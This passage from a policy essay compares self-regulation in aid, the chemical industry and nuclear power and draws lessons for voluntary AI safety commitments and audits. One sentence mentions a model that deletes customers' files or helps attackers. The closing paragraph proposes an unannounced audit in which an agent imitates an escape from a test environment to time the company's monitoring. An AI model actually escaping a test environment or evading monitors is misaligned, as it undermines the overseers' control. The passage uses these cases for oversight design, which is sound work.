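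The codes were as loose as many of those in aid. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, so a company could comply by making very small cuts. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short in its first decade.

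King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They could test this because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They took reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production and compared the prediction with what it released.

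Companies that polluted more than others with the same type of production were more likely to be members, as club theory would predict for a scheme without penalties. One analysis found that members improved more slowly than other companies, while another, which adjusted for lasting differences between companies, found that membership made no significant difference. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have reported a large reduction while improving more slowly than non-members.

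Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A company with old, dirty plants might join to get help and would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using facts about a company's other plants. If Dow joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, that pressure would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. An early version of the study found no average reduction in pollution intensity. The version published in 2013 found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The size of the effect depends on the method, but neither version found an average benefit.

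In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. Membership reduced them by 69% in the main estimate, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the reduction is more certain than its size. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. The paper puts the cost of accidents in the American industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. By the same reasoning, an AI company should be quicker to fix a model that deletes customers' files than one that helps an attacker harm strangers.

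The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they count against assuming that an outside audit will make a weak code strong.

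The industry's own account is more favourable. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, the association's members are three times safer than other chemical companies. That comparison does not show how safe those members would have been outside the programme.

### The nuclear operators' inspections

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission studied INPO closely as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked in a 2011 report.

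INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and involved a team of about 20. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they inspected. According to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), it now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

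INPO graded every site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

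INPO's hardest early test was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's answers did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure did not work until the government acted. King and Lenox borrow a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that INPO succeeded partly because the NRC could punish its members.

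The nuclear industry now has far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. Safety also paid for itself to some extent, since one simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

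*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, lists reasons why other industries have struggled to copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation. Nuclear utilities had been through one shared crisis, served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and the Hugging Face break-in has not yet threatened the survival of the whole industry.

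INPO is now having trouble recruiting start-ups, which are more like AI companies than its existing members are. Camacho found that only one of the nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC's chair has also defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If those plans go ahead, INPO's success will have helped to weaken the regulator that made INPO effective.

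### Whether aid looks typical

| | Core Humanitarian Standard | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | At most one in six endorsers has had an outside audit | About 160 of 1,500 firms in 1996 | Every US nuclear utility |
| Who checks | The agency itself or outside auditors | The company itself, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities |
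| Cost of a bad result | Sometimes a certificate and the funding tied to it | Little in the first decade | Higher premiums, a shutdown or executives' jobs |
| Measured result | Higher audit scores; the rate of abuse is unknown | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | Fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group |

Self-regulation in aid looks much more like self-regulation in the chemical industry than in nuclear power. In both aid and chemicals, many organisations stayed outside the schemes, members assessed themselves for years, and a bad result seldom had serious consequences. Three sectors are too few to establish what is normal, but the resemblance makes it less likely that the aid record is peculiar to charities working in war zones. INPO, the nuclear industry's scheme, is better evidence of what voluntary schemes can achieve under favourable conditions than of what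 usually happens.

The 2023 White House commitments on AI were closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. The 2026 accord includes one of INPO's features, a report that senior people have to read. But each board will see only its own company's results, so no chief executive will have to explain a bad grade to competitors.

### What others have concluded about AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw more hopeful lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry bodies to have been key to improving safety. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. These two industries may be favourable cases, though, because a crash or meltdown hurts every company's business and a government regulator backs the voluntary scheme.

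Critics of such comparisons say that AI is too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, mostly about weapons and treaties, to think about AI. It lists objections to the analogy, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, develops unpredictably and divides experts over its risks. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because people can learn from finding out why a policy would not transfer. This reasoning supports using the aid record to identify possible failures more than it supports using aid statistics to make forecasts, since a base rate requires similar cases.

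Thomas answers the objection about rivalry with an example from finance. Brokers compete fiercely, but FINRA can make them follow common rules because Congress requires them to be members and a government agency approves the rules. He would give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers over AI developers. His proposal is plausible, but it would replace voluntary commitments with mandatory rules.

Weil's side of the debate worries most about the accord's auditors. He compares auditors that AI developers choose and pay with the credit-rating agencies that discredited themselves in the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped around for lenient ratings. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it. But he accepts that this would do little to address extreme catastrophes, because an insurer would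 go bankrupt long before it paid for one.

Two other works are pessimistic about companies checking themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample, because the companies define safety, test for it and interpret the results. It appeared in April, before six companies promised to hire auditors. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some claims about how a company runs its models mean little without a trusted outside verifier. It accepts that an industry consortium could set one up, which is roughly what aid agencies did with HQAI.

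### The case that AI companies will do better, or worse

An optimist could point out that AI companies don't have most of the aid sector's excuses. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, less than $4 million per utility. The accord's signatories could easily afford the same, and they would not have to send inspectors into a war zone. A developer can also keep records of what its model did, let an outsider repeat a test, and correct a fault in every copy it runs, whereas an aid agency that dismisses one abuser has not prevented abuse by others.

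A pessimist would reply that Oxfam's managers had less to gain from silence than an AI company might. By speaking up, they risked losing grants and a good name, whereas a company that delays a leading model could lose billions and fall behind its competitors. Secrecy also rules out inspection by peers, which is the cheapest kind. A utility could let engineers from another plant inspect its control room, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's staff study its training methods. It would need independent inspectors on industry salaries, who are scarce when the companies are hiring the same people.

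AI companies should be able to do better than most charities at duties that cost little, such as publishing a framework, logging incidents or answering complaints, so the optimist's argument is stronger there. The pessimist's argument is stronger for promises to hold back a profitable product, because money does not help companies keep them and competition does the most damage. Forecasters should therefore expect AI companies to do better than the aid record suggests on the low-cost duties, and worse on promises to hold back products.

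### Which lessons carry over

Despite these differences, the lessons about how organisations treat scrutiny apply best to AI companies. Vague wording protected chemical companies as well as aid agencies. Executives in any sector have reasons to judge their own work generously, and a warning that has to pass through the person it accuses can be lost in an AI company as easily as in Haiti. Evidence from all three of the other sectors also supports the need for someone outside the industry who can punish breaches.

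The aid sector's figures on self-scoring and audit uptake are a poor guide to how AI companies will behave. Its timetable is also a poor guide, because AI companies cannot take the thirteen years that the aid sector took to move from a code to an auditable standard.

The lesson about audits is the hardest to judge, because aid agencies' scores rose after repeated audits but chemical plants did not become measurably cleaner or safer after certification. An AI auditor should therefore test performance as well as read policies. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations watched operators respond to simulated emergencies. An AI auditor could similarly have a harmless agent imitate an escape from a test environment, without telling the monitoring team, and time how long the company takes to notice and stop it.
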